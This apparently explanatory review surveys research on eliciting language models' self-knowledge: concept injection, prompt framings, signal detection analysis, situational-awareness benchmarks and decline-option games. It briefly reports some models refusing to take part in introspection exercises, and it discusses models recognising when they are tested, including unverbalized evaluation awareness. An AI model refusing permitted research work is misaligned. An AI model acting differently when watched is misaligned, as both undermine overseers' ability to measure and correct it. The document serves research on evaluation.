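# How weak elicitation understates what AI models know about themselves

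## What is being measured, and how a test can miss it

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluently about themselves, and researchers increasingly test how much of it is true. Such a test can miss an ability that the model has. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted a concept in the internal processing of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a freely available model, and then asked it whether it detected one. The model answered "no", giving "yes" a probability of 0.3%, compared with 0.2% when they had planted nothing. Yet its later layers contained a clear signal for "yes", which faded just before the output.

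Anyone who read only the answers would have concluded that the model noticed nothing. That mistake matters most where somebody relies on the negative result. For example, a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, may include an inability argument, which claims that a model cannot cause some harm because it lacks an ability the harm requires. The opposite mistake is just as easy. A prompt that urges a model to look inward may produce more reports of inner states without making them more accurate, and counting "yes" answers does not show whether the prompt revealed real self-knowledge or only produced more claims of it.

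### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer it computes a long list of numbers for every token, called *activations*. Each layer works on the output of the one below, and a token's activations can depend on those of earlier tokens but not later ones. From the last token's activations in the top layer, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) points out that whatever a model has worked out about a passage can therefore affect its answer only through the tokens that follow the passage, which are those of the question and the place where the answer begins. The passage's activations may hold information that never reaches those later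 tokens.

Since a model is a program, anyone with access to its files can record its activations. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to read one property from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. Training finds the weighted sum of activations that best separates true statements from false ones. The *logit lens*, which needs no such training, translates a middle layer's activations into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used it to find the hidden "yes".

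Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. The resulting *base model* continues documents and may or may not answer a question. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues, and in preference training it learns to favour whichever of two answers people or another AI preferred. During post-training, the model may also pick up habits of talking about itself, such as denying that it has any inner states to report. If so, post-training can change the result of a self-knowledge test without changing what the model knows about itself.

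### The abilities in question

*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work on metacognition and finds no agreed definition. Some papers apply the word to any model that revises a draft, others only to judgments a model makes from its own internal representations. In this report, *metacognition* means monitoring, reporting or regulating one's own cognitive processes. In a typical task, a model answers many quiz questions and rates its confidence in each answer. The tester then checks whether the ratings are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that knows little can still do well if it is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

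*Self-knowledge* is true information a model has about itself, such as what it knows or how it will behave. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) tests whether models can predict if they would refuse a request. The researchers then make the request in several variants and count the refusals, so they can compare the prediction with the model's own behavior rather than with someone's opinion of how harmful the request is. A model could pass without introspecting, by relying on what it learned in training about the requests AI assistants tend to refuse.

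*Introspection* requires more. The model's report must be accurate, the internal state it describes must cause it, and the model must not have inferred it from the input alone. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gives an example that falls short. A model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model is right, but it learned the phrase in training and would repeat it whatever its internal state. Lindsey also excludes reports that a model could read off its own earlier output, and requires the model to register its state before putting it into words. The experiments give only indirect evidence that models meet this last condition. In one task from *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) had models predict a given word of their own future reply, anywhere from the first to the tenth, without writing out any reasoning.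 They then had other models predict the same word. If the other models do as well, the result is no evidence of *privileged access*, which is information about a model's states that the model has and an outside observer of its input does not. Across the paper's tasks, models on average predicted themselves better than other models predicted them.

*Situational awareness* is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, and its ability to act on that knowledge. A tester might ask whether the model can look up today's news in the current session, then watch whether it makes any up. Other definitions are wider. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) counts any accurate picture of the external environment as situational awareness, and treats self-knowledge separately.

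*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is one component of situational awareness. The simplest task shows a model a transcript and asks whether it comes from a test or from real use; leading models do this well above chance. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *verbalized* evaluation awareness, where the model writes in its reasoning that this looks like a test, from the *unverbalized* kind, which leaves no trace in the text and which researchers look for in the model's activations. The unverbalized kind is hard to study because researchers have nothing to check their activation probes against. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an attempt to solve this by training a model to print a section sign (§)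 whenever it recognises a test, but never to mention the test in words. Researchers use a *model organism*, a model deliberately trained to have a known property, to find out whether their detection methods work.

### Planting a state to ask about

Most questions about a model's inner states have no known correct answer. In *concept injection*, the method used in the opening case, researchers create a state in the model and then ask the model about it, so they have a known answer to check the reply against.

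The experimenter first makes a *steering vector*, a direction in activation space that represents a concept. Lindsey asked the model to "Tell me about" a word, recorded the activations just before the reply began, and subtracted the average activations for many other words to leave what was specific to that word. Adding the vector to a model's activations pushes its output towards the concept, and adding it strongly enough makes the model talk about little else. Lindsey then gave the model a prompt explaining that an experimenter could inject thoughts into it, added the vector in one layer while the model responded, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. On control trials, Lindsey added no vector.

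In such an experiment, the *detection rate* is the share of trials with something to detect in which the model reports it, and the *false positive rate* is the share of trials with nothing to detect in which the model reports something. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, noticed and named the concept on about 20% of injection trials, and none of the released Claude models claimed an injected thought in 100 control trials. A report counted only if it came before the model had mentioned the concept, because after that the model could have noticed its own odd wording. Lindsey also injected the same vectors before unrelated questions whose answer was "no" and saw no rise in "yes" answers, which is evidence against the idea that the vectors merely make a model more agreeable.

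The 20% figure comes from the best settings, with the concept injected about two thirds of the way up the model's layers. The model mostly failed to report weaker injections, and much stronger ones made it produce garbled text or focus so much on the concept that it ignored the question. A tester who had chosen a different strength or layer could have recorded a figure close to zero.

### Competence and performance

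Psychologists have long distinguished competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, the behaviour a test records. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence for language models as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or have the competence and fail because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers studying language models apply the distinction almost entirely in one direction, looking for tricks when a model succeeds but treating failure as proof that the capacity is missing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that passing one test does not establish a capacity and failing it does not rule the capacity out.

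The design of a test can affect whether infants show metacognition. Children under four often do badly when an adult asks them what they know, which can look like a lack of metacognition. Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016), in *Infants ask for help when they know they don’t know*, used a nonverbal test. They hid a toy under one of two boxes, made 20-month-olds wait 3 to 12 seconds, and had them point to the box they wanted. Half of the 80 infants had learned beforehand that they could turn to their caregiver for help instead. These infants pointed to the right box 66% of the time, compared with 56% for the others and 50% expected from guessing.

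Greater motivation might explain such a difference, but then the infants with the help option should have given more right answers. They gave about as many right answers as the others and fewer wrong ones, as one would expect if they asked for help when they were about to make a mistake. They also asked more often after longer waits and when a curtain had kept them from seeing where the toy went. Fourteen of the 40 infants with the option never used it, and their accuracy was no better than the control group's. They may have been unable to monitor their own memory, or they may not have understood that they could ask for help, in which case the improved test could also have missed the ability.

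Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied this reasoning to machines. A *task demand* is a difficulty that a test adds but that is unrelated to the ability under study. To find out whether a model knows English grammar, a tester can show it "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs" and ask which is more correct. Or the tester can check which sentence the model gives the higher probability, so that the model doesn't have to interpret an instruction. Hu and Frank ran both versions on 13 base models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They also ran a similar comparison, on the same models, between free answers and a choice among fixed options.

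Models generally did better on the less demanding version, and the advantage was larger for smaller models. This link with size was statistically significant for analogies, word prediction and grammar, but not for the fourth kind of task, trick questions that invite a wrong intuitive answer. One family of models, Pythia, showed little change with size. When Hu and Frank tested a single model at ten points in its training, the less demanding version also revealed the model's abilities earlier.

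None of their tasks concerned self-knowledge, so extending the result from grammar to introspection is an analogy. If anything, the problem should be worse for introspection. A base model already assigns probabilities to sentences, so using them to measure its grammar adds almost no task demands. No comparable measure exists for whether a model has noticed an injected concept. The tester has to ask, and hardly any training text would have prepared the model to answer.

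### Five steps from ability to score

A test can detect an ability only if the information is present in the model, the model understands the question, the information reaches the output, the model is disposed to say it, and the scorer recognises the answer. A failure at any of these points can produce the same result, an ability marked as absent.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, measured several of these breaks in small models. Their main task was deciding whether a conclusion follows from some premises, where the right answer is never in doubt. They measured how well a score separates valid from invalid conclusions by the chance that a random valid one scores higher than a random invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

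Sometimes the information really is missing. In a second task, a model had to say where an ant ends up after a series of moves. On paths of four to six moves, even a probe reached only 0.58. It is fair to conclude that the information is absent here, with the small reservation that a linear probe could miss information that the activations encode nonlinearly.

A model that misunderstands a question can score worse than one that guesses. When Villuri and colleagues had models answer with arbitrary letters instead of YES and NO, one model scored 0.03 under one ordering of the options because it nearly always reached the right verdict but gave the wrong letter.

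Laubrock documents information that models hold internally but don't express in their answers. In a pilot study, commercial models judged whether short German chat messages came from a human or an AI. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written the AI messages themselves, yet they labelled at most 7% and 14% of their own messages as AI, depending on the prompt. Laubrock could not examine the internals of those two models, but did so for six open models. Probes of their internal activations distinguished human from AI texts well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. There seems to be no general rule for whether post-training makes such answers better or worse. On average, it made them worse on this task. On another task, judging whether negated statements are true, it fixed the poor answers of several base models, in which a probe could already read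 the truth almost perfectly.

The starkest failure in Villuri and colleagues' tests came from a model's disposition to answer YES. Their smallest model answered YES to all 1,200 logic problems, though half called for NO. But the margin by which it preferred YES to NO was larger for valid conclusions, and separated them from invalid ones at 0.89. When the researchers adjusted the margin required to count an answer as YES, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt did about as well. Lindsey found a different disposition in some older Claude models, which were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises at all. Versions trained against refusals did better, though several of them also claimed to detect thoughts that nobody had injected.

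Scoring can also understate a model's ability. In the logic tests, 113 of a larger model's 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Counting those as errors put its accuracy at 84.8%, below that of a model half its size, but its accuracy on the replies that contained an answer was 93.7%. Concept injection replies are harder to score. After an injection of "ocean", one model denied detecting any thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm. Lindsey counts that as a failure, but allows that some introspective process may have occurred and that an impulse to refuse could have masked it.

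*Elicitation* is whatever a tester does to bring an ability out through these steps, whether by prompts, tools, training or reading internal states. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's performance on a test and its performance under the best known elicitation. Nobody can rule out a better, undiscovered method, so the real gap could be large even when the measured gap is small.

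### Telling sensitivity from readiness to say yes

Disposition needs separate treatment, because it affects every test with a yes-or-no answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for the same problem in human subjects, assumes that a subject has some amount of internal evidence on each trial and says yes when the evidence passes a threshold. Evidence varies from trial to trial. It tends to be higher when there is something to detect, but the two ranges overlap. *Discriminability*, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, in units of the spread; it expresses how well the subject tells the two kinds of trial apart, whatever its readiness to say yes. The *criterion* is the threshold itself, or how much internal evidence the subject needs before it says yes. A tester can estimate discriminability from the two rates:

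d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false positive rate)

The function z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A rate of 50% gives 0, 16% gives about −1, and 2.3% gives about −2. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the matching formula for the criterion, c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false positive rate)]. A value of zero means the threshold is midway between the two averages, and a positive value means it is more cautious.

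Suppose, as an invented example, that two models take the same concept injection test.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 16% | 69% |
| False positive rate | 2.3% | 31% |
| z(detection rate) | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| z(false positive rate) | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Discriminability d′ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Criterion c | 1.5 | 0 |

Model B reports more than four times as many injections as model A, but it is no better at telling when one has happened. It just says yes on less evidence. Overall accuracy is also misleading, since with equal numbers of trials with and without an injection, A is right 57% of the time and B 69%. Now suppose A and B are one model under two different prompts. A tester who tried only the first prompt would underrate the model. A tester who switched to the second would see the share of injections reported rise from 16% to 69% and might announce a hidden ability, although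 the new prompt had only lowered the criterion.

The same calculation applies to the other tasks. For predicted refusals, the trials with something to detect are the requests the model actually refuses. For confidence ratings, they are the model's correct answers. Liu and colleagues explain that researchers usually divide the confidence result by the model's discriminability on the questions themselves, so that questions that are easy for the model don't inflate its metacognition score.

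A change of criterion cannot turn d′ negative, as Laubrock points out, because a general lean towards one answer shifts all trials alike. If a model says yes more often when there is nothing to detect than when there is, its evidence for yes must be stronger on the trials with nothing to detect. The formula for d′ also breaks down at rates of exactly 0% or 100%, where z is infinite, so researchers apply a small correction to the counts. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such a correction. Every model's detection rate in that study was close to 100%, so the differences in d′ reflected false positives alone.

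This affects the best-known result in the field, Lindsey's finding of about 20% detections and no false positives in 100 trials. Those figures give a d′ of about 1.7 with the usual correction. But 100 trials without a false positive are also compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 3%, which would lower d′ to about 1, the same as for the two invented models. The 20% counts only trials in which the model also named the concept, so d′ could be higher for noticing an injection regardless of whether the model names it. The figures do establish that the model's criterion is very cautious, so it will fail to report an injection on many trials in which it has some evidence of one.

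## Asking the model: how wording changes the result

The 20% detection rate and the cautious criterion behind it come from a single prompt, which tells the model that half of the trials will contain an injected thought. Lindsey first published the results in October 2025, for nine released Claude models. Opus 4 did about as well as Opus 4.1, and the other seven did worse. Among those seven, the more capable models were not reliably better.

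Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers and rejected incoherent ones. Each combination of model, layer and strength had 50 trials, so the 20% figure is based on about ten successes.

A model might pass this test without detecting the injected concept, because the injection makes it more likely to talk about that concept, and under this prompt the easiest way to do so is to claim a detection. Lindsey therefore changed the last line to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 could now mention the injected concept without claiming a detection, yet its detection rate was 18% (nine of 50 trials). This result counts against that explanation, although with so few trials the true rate could be from about 10% to 31%.

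Leaving out the explanation had a much larger effect. When Lindsey only asked, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes on 42% of injection trials but also on 20% of trials without an injection, which gives a low d′ of about 0.6. Just two of the 50 replies under injection suggested any awareness of the planted concept. In a related task, where models had to name the word they were thinking about while reading a sentence, deleting the instruction "Answer immediately" substantially lowered the Opus models' performance, though Lindsey reports this only as an informal observation.

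Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used nearly the same prompt to test two of the largest freely available models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. When concepts were injected at the best layer, Qwen claimed a detection in 54% of its coherent replies and Llama in 32%. Neither model claimed one in any control trial (30 for one model and 50 for the other). Qwen named the right concept in at most 14% of replies, and Llama in at most 13%.

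Lederman and Mahowald then changed the model's fixed reply before the question from "Ok." to the injected concept, such as "Bread." At the layers where this helped most, Qwen3-235B named the concept in 24% of replies instead of 6%, and claimed a detection in 34% instead of 23%. It still never claimed a detection when nothing was injected. A tester who counts only correctly named concepts, as Lindsey does, would see a large improvement even though the new prompt contained the answer.

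### Asking after the injection has ended

In Lindsey's experiment, the steering vector was still active while the model wrote its answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed it before asking. Their method depends on the *KV cache*, where a language model stores intermediate results for every token it has processed so that it can use them when processing later tokens.

The researchers fix the text of a two-turn conversation in advance. The first message describes the intervention and may include a background document, and a nearly empty reply follows. While the model processes both, the steering vector acts on layers 21 to 42 of its 64. The researchers then remove the vector, add a second message that asks about the injection, and begin the model's reply with "The answer is". They record how probable "yes" and "no" are as the next word. The text is the same with and without an injection,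 so any difference in these probabilities must come from the altered entries in the cache.

Every result for the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (Qwen-32B), is an average over nine concepts, such as bread, cats, truth and death, with ten versions of each steering vector. Working with probabilities also makes very small effects visible. Reliably detecting the difference between 0.3% and 0.2% that the plainest prompt produced would otherwise take about 40,000 ordinary answers in each condition.

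### Four framings and six backgrounds

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues described the intervention in four ways:

- The *accurate* framing describes injecting thoughts into the model's neural activity and asks whether it detects one.
- The *false* framing describes fine-tuning the model's weights towards a concept, which nobody had done, and asks whether it detects that.
- The *vague* framing mentions an undisclosed way to make a concept more salient and asks whether some concept seems particularly salient right now.
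- The *poetic* framing speaks of echoes and lingering traces and asks whether anything is echoing.

They combined each framing with one of five documents or with none. The introspection document describes how information flows through the KV cache, argues that models can in principle introspect, and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The other four, all about the same length as the first, are mock-Latin filler, a poetic text about attention, a cheerful text about gardening, and a history of introspection in human psychology.

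The table gives the main results. Accuracy is the average of the probability of "yes" with an injection and the probability of "no" without one, so guessing would score 50%. The last five rows come from smaller replications on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which used three versions of each vector.

| Model | Framing | Document | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | Accurate | None | 50.1% |
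| Qwen-32B | Accurate | Introspection | 69.6% |
| Qwen-32B | Accurate | Any other | 42–57% |
| Qwen-32B | False | None | about 52% |
| Qwen-32B | False | Introspection | 84% |
| Qwen-32B | False | Any other | at most 61% |
| Qwen-32B | Vague | None | 68% |
| Qwen-32B | Vague | Filler | 84.0% |
| Qwen-32B | Vague | Any other | 72% or more |
| Qwen-32B | Poetic | Psychology | about 50% |
| Llama-70B | Accurate | None | 75.2% |
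| Llama-70B | Accurate | Introspection | 37.9% |
| Qwen-72B | Accurate | None | 55% |
| Qwen-72B | Accurate | Introspection | 88.6% |
| Qwen-72B | False | Poetic | 96.6% |

With the accurate framing, adding the introspection document raised the probability of "yes" under injection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. If we treat these probabilities as rates, d′ (the model's sensitivity to injection) rose from about 0.1 to about 2.2. A greater readiness to say "yes" cannot explain this, because it alone would have produced a detection rate of only about 1.1% at a false positive rate of 0.8%.

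The poetic document, which encourages the reader to trust whatever stands out, had a very different effect under the same framing. With it, the model said yes 47% of the time when no concept had been injected, and less often when one had. Its answers were therefore worse than guesses, but counting only claims of detection would have made both documents look like great improvements on the plain prompt.

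Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. They measured the result in bits, where guessing would give 0 and perfect identification 3.17. Just below the top layer, the accurate framing gave 0.61 bits without a document and 1.05 with the introspection document, so the document improved identification too. Across the 24 prompts, those that improved detection tended to improve identification (a correlation of 0.68), though in the two larger models the correlation was weak and not statistically significant. The highest value, 1.66 bits, came from the poetic framing with the psychology text, even though the model's yes-or-no answers under that prompt were no better than chance. A tester who had used that prompt and asked only the yes-or-no question would have missed the model's ability to identify the concept.

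### Results without a tidy explanation

Under the vague framing, a document of meaningless mock Latin gave Qwen-32B the best score of all, 84.0%, compared with 68% for no document. The mock Latin hardly helped under the accurate and false framings. If the introspection document helped because it explained the situation, meaningless text should not have helped under any framing.

Adding any of the documents may have helped because the steering vector acts on the whole first message, including the document. The longer the document, the more altered tokens the model can draw on when it answers the question. This cannot explain the differences between the five documents, which have similar lengths. Filler may have done better than meaningful text because it introduces fewer concepts that compete with the injected one. A text about gardening, for example, could make gardening salient and give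 the model something to report even when nobody has injected a concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested neither idea. They could do so by putting the document in the second message, after the vector is gone, and by checking what the model names when it says yes without an injection.

The larger Llama-70B already scored 75.2% with the accurate framing and no document. Adding the introspection document lowered its accuracy to 37.9%, largely because the model then said yes on 97% of trials without an injection. An accuracy of 37.9% implies that it said yes on only about 73% of trials with one. General agreeableness would have left accuracy at 50% or above, so the document did more than make the model agreeable. With the document, the model was less likely to say yes when there was an injection than when there wasn't.

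Perhaps an injection disrupts the model and moves it away from its usual answer. That would fit Llama-70B, where injection raised the rate of "yes" when it was low and lowered it when it was high. It fits Qwen-32B less well, because with the poetic document that model was already close to undecided, and injection pushed it further towards "no".

The subject of the document mattered little for Qwen-72B. Under the accurate framing, it scored 55% without a document and between 79% and 94% with any of the five. Its best score, 96.6%, came with the false framing and the poetic document. A prompt that elicits more of what one model knows can elicit less from another. The document that helped Qwen-32B most under the accurate framing gave Qwen-72B no particular advantage and lowered Llama-70B's score.

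### Questions with known answers

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, like Lindsey, checked whether an injection pushes a model towards "yes" whatever the question. They used 34 unrelated control questions. For sixteen, the answer was obviously "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and for eight it was obviously "yes". Six were matters of taste or convention, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. The last four, called "confusing", were easy to get wrong but had the correct answer "no", such as whether snakes have eyelids or whether the model can remember previous conversations.

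Under the accurate framing, injection shifted answers to the obvious questions by less than 0.2 percentage points, to the matters of taste by at most 8, and to the confusing questions by up to 25.8. With the introspection document, the answer to the question about injection shifted more than any of these, by 39.1 points. With several other prompts, however, it shifted less than the answers to the confusing questions.

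The obvious questions offer less reassurance than they seem to. Suppose an injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by ten for any question. A probability of 0.01% would rise only to about 0.1%, too small a change to notice, while a probability of 20% would rise to 71%. Questions whose answers the model is sure of are therefore poor tests for a general push toward "yes". The confusing questions are better tests, and the model's answers to them did shift, though there were only four.

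The main result survives the objection better than most of the others. With the introspection document and no injection, Qwen-32B gave "yes" a probability of 0.8%, so it was far from evenly split between "yes" and "no". Injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 80. A similar increase on the obvious "no" questions should have been visible unless their starting probabilities of "yes" were extremely small. With the same document, the probability of "yes" also changed less on the confusing questions than on the question about injection. In 16 of the 24 conditions, the researchers also replaced the steering vectors with random ones of the same size. The random vectors raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 percentage points on average, compared with 21.1 for real concepts. The exception was the vague framing with the poetic document, where random vectors raised it by 10.9 points and real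 ones by 45.1.

### Seven wordings and six dialogue formats

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) reached a less dramatic conclusion about wording. They used the method of Lindsey, who is a co-author, in which the vector is still active while the model answers. They tested seven versions of the prompt on Qwen3-235B and Gemma3-27B, a smaller model from Google.

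Four versions of the prompt worked in both models, with moderate detection rates and no false positives: the original, Lindsey's version with the concept of the model's own choice, one that claimed a 20% injection rate and asked for caution, and one that rewarded detection but penalised naming any concept. The last is further evidence against the shortcut, because the penalty removed any reason to claim detection just to talk about the concept.

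Two versions of the prompt led to fewer detections and more false positives in both models. One asked whether the model noticed anything unusual, without mentioning injections. The other described an injection as a strong association or something on the tip of the tongue. The first result matches Lindsey's experience with Opus 4.1. The second is harder to explain, because the vague framing also replaced technical language with a description of how the thought might seem from the inside, and it helped Qwen-32B a lot.

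The seventh version required the answer in a rigid format, "Detection: Yes" or "Detection: No". This suppressed detection in Gemma3-27B but not in Qwen3-235B. Testers like such formats because a program can score the answers without a judge, but they can hide the ability, perhaps because the model must answer in the first word or two. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used a similar format in all 24 of their prompts, where the answer had to follow "The answer is". The format could therefore explain some of the near-zero result under the plain prompt, but we can't tell how much without a prompt that omits it.

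Incidental details of the prompt, such as the trial number, can also change the result. Macar and colleagues numbered their trials from 1 to 10, and Gemma3-27B made no false claims in that range. But when the prompt contained "Trial 30", the model reliably claimed to detect a thought about apples. The zero false positive rate therefore doesn't hold for every version of the prompt.

They also varied the format of the dialogue in Gemma3-27B. The usual chat format worked best. When they removed the special markers around each turn, removed the roles altogether, or had the "user" do the detecting, detection fell but did not disappear, and false positives stayed at zero. Two formats that turned the exchange into fiction failed because the model made up detections, perhaps because it was writing a story about an AI noticing things. In one, a researcher called Alice questioned an AI called Bob,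 and in the other, the model had to write a scene in which an AI reports its internal state.

Both Macar and colleagues and Lederman and Mahowald studied Qwen3-235B, but the former conclude that the ability to detect injected thoughts is robust, while the latter call the same kind of test "highly prompt-sensitive". The findings are compatible because the studies changed the question in different ways. Macar and colleagues reworded the question about injected thoughts and found that detection mostly persisted. Lederman and Mahowald kept the set-up but asked about other things, such as whether the model could feel hands, and found that injection also produced false "yes" answers to these questions. However, at the layers and strengths they trusted most, these false answers were rarer than claims of an injected thought.

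The contrast with Qwen-32B is more puzzling, since its results depended almost entirely on the wording. One difference is that Macar and colleagues left the vector in place during the answer, whereas Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed it beforehand, leaving only traces in the model's cache. A favourable prompt may matter more when the evidence is faint. But the models also differ, and nobody has run both designs on the same model with the same prompts.

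### Reminding a model what it is

Researchers had tried to fix misunderstandings with a better prompt before anyone injected concepts. In 2024, Laine and colleagues released the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which has 16 tasks with more than 12,000 questions about what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. In one task, the model reads a passage and must say whether it would most likely have seen such a text in pretraining, fine-tuning, testing or deployment.

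A model can fail such questions because it learned from text that people wrote and so answers as a person would. SAD therefore has two kinds of prompt. The plain prompt gives minimal instructions, and the *situating prompt* adds a reminder that the model is a language model. Some tasks have a longer situating prompt, with guidance on what language models can and cannot do or on how developers train and test them. The reminder doesn't include the specific answers, so a better score with it would suggest that the model had the knowledge but had not applied it to itself.

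Inspect Evals' *SAD*, part of a collection of tests that the UK AI Security Institute maintains, covers the five multiple-choice tasks. Its developers reran two older models in December 2025 and largely reproduced the original scores. On questions where a human's answer would be wrong for a model, Claude 3 Haiku scored 60% with the plain prompt, and Claude 3 Opus scored 95% with the situating prompt, which reminds the model what it is. Opus is also the stronger model, so the 35-point difference can't be attributed to the reminder alone. Isolating the reminder's effect requires comparing both prompts on the same model. Opus scored only 47% on telling the four stages apart, even with the reminder, which suggests that it needed more than the reminder to do well.

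Some changes of wording made little difference. When the developers of Inspect Evals changed the current year in one task's long prompt from 2024 to 2025, the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano moved by less than half a percentage point. The developers also give a reply in the wrong format the score of a random guess instead of zero, which avoids one of the errors that can make an ability look absent.

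Scores have risen a good deal since 2024. TakeOverBench's *Situational Awareness*, a web page that tracks results on the multiple-choice tasks, listed Claude 3 Opus at 67%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79% and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 85%. The list had no later model in spring 2026, and no regularly updated public ranking exists. A better prompt has little room to raise the strongest recent models' scores on these questions. Tasks outside the multiple-choice set, such as recognising one's own writing, are harder.

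### Misunderstanding, denial or length

With the introspection document, Qwen-32B scored 84% when given a false description of the intervention and 70% when given an accurate one. This rules out a simple version of the most benign explanation for why wording matters so much, that the model misunderstands the question. If Qwen-32B had failed because it did not know what the researchers had done, a false description should have made it do worse. The model seems either not to need a correct account of the intervention or to be unable to tell one kind of intervention from another.

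Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that a model may represent what is currently prominent more naturally than what somebody did to its activations, which would make the vague question closer to something it can answer. But the vague question may also be easier. An injected concept could lead a model to report that cats seem salient, even if the model hasn't registered that anyone intervened. The higher scores under the vague wording could therefore mean that it elicits the same ability better, or that it tests a lesser one.

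The other leading explanation is trained denial. A question about thoughts in the model's "mind" may trigger a habit of denying that it has any. Qwen-32B's answers under the accurate framing fit this explanation well. The first message in that framing ends by saying that a concept has been injected into the model, even on control trials. A model that simply believed this would answer "yes" every time, but without a document, Qwen-32B answered "no" more than 99% of the time.

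The introspection document directly contradicts such a denial, opening with the claim that models can introspect after all. The gardening document is just as upbeat and its opening follows the same pattern, but its subject is growing vegetables on a small balcony. It did not help much under the accurate framing, so a cheerful tone and general talk of overturned assumptions are not enough. However, denial cannot explain everything, because in Qwen-72B, gardening advice and mock Latin, which contradict no denial, helped about as much as the argument for introspection.

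Length is the easiest explanation to test because the documents have matched lengths. In Qwen-32B, length was not the main reason the introspection document worked under the accurate and false framings, since filler of the same length did little. Under the vague framing, and in Qwen-72B, much of the gain could come from length or the larger number of altered tokens.

The grid cannot separate misunderstanding from denial because the introspection document addresses both. It describes a mechanism, claims that the ability exists, and reports that other models have shown it. Testing one document with only the mechanism and another with only the claim would help tell them apart. Even then, prompts could not show where a denial came from. A model might deny introspection because post-training rewarded such answers, or because its pretraining text rarely portrays an AI that can introspect. To distinguish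 these causes, researchers have to change the model or compare it at different stages of training. Macar and colleagues disabled Gemma3-27B's internal signal for refusal, which raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from zero to 7.3%. This supports trained denial in Gemma3-27B, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not test whether the same signal suppresses "yes" answers in Qwen-32B.

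## Testing self-knowledge through choices instead of statements

Better wording can't make a model's statements about itself trustworthy. Even a model without a trained habit of denial can produce a convincing account of its doubts and certainties by imitating the many people it has read describing theirs. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) therefore uses an approach from research on animals. It ignores what models say about themselves and gives them games in which they would score better by acting on what they know.

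### The option to decline

Psychologists can't ask a monkey whether it remembers a picture, but they can let it choose between a memory test, with a large reward for a right answer, and a small guaranteed reward. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* explains that declining the test may be equivalent to a person saying "I do not remember".

*Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes an experiment of this kind by Hampton, in which rhesus macaques had to recognise a picture after a delay. Their accuracy fell as the delay grew. When they could decline tests, they turned down those with long delays and still did well on the ones they took. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* reports that macaques were also right more often on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take, a difference that would not have appeared if they had declined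 at random.

An animal might pass such a test without monitoring its memory, by learning to avoid the kinds of trials that have rarely earned a reward. To rule this out, researchers have held back the rewards until after several trials, or checked whether the animal still declines sensibly in a new task. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports a consensus that simple learning of this kind can't fully explain the results, but adds that no test design rules out every other explanation. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* states that the cue behind the choice must also be private to the animal. A monkey that declines whenever the delay feels long doesn't meet this condition, because an experimenter can time the delay too.

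### The Delegate Game

Ackerman first gave each model a baseline test with no option to pass on a question. The questions came from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions with short answers. Ackerman also converted each set to the other's format, which made four sets.

In the game, the prompt opens with a record of 50 earlier questions. The record shows the model's own answers, without marking them right or wrong, and whether a fictitious teammate got each question right, so the model can work out how good the teammate is. The model then receives new questions and, without being asked how confident it is, either answers each one or delegates it to the teammate. The aim is for the team to get as many questions right as possible.

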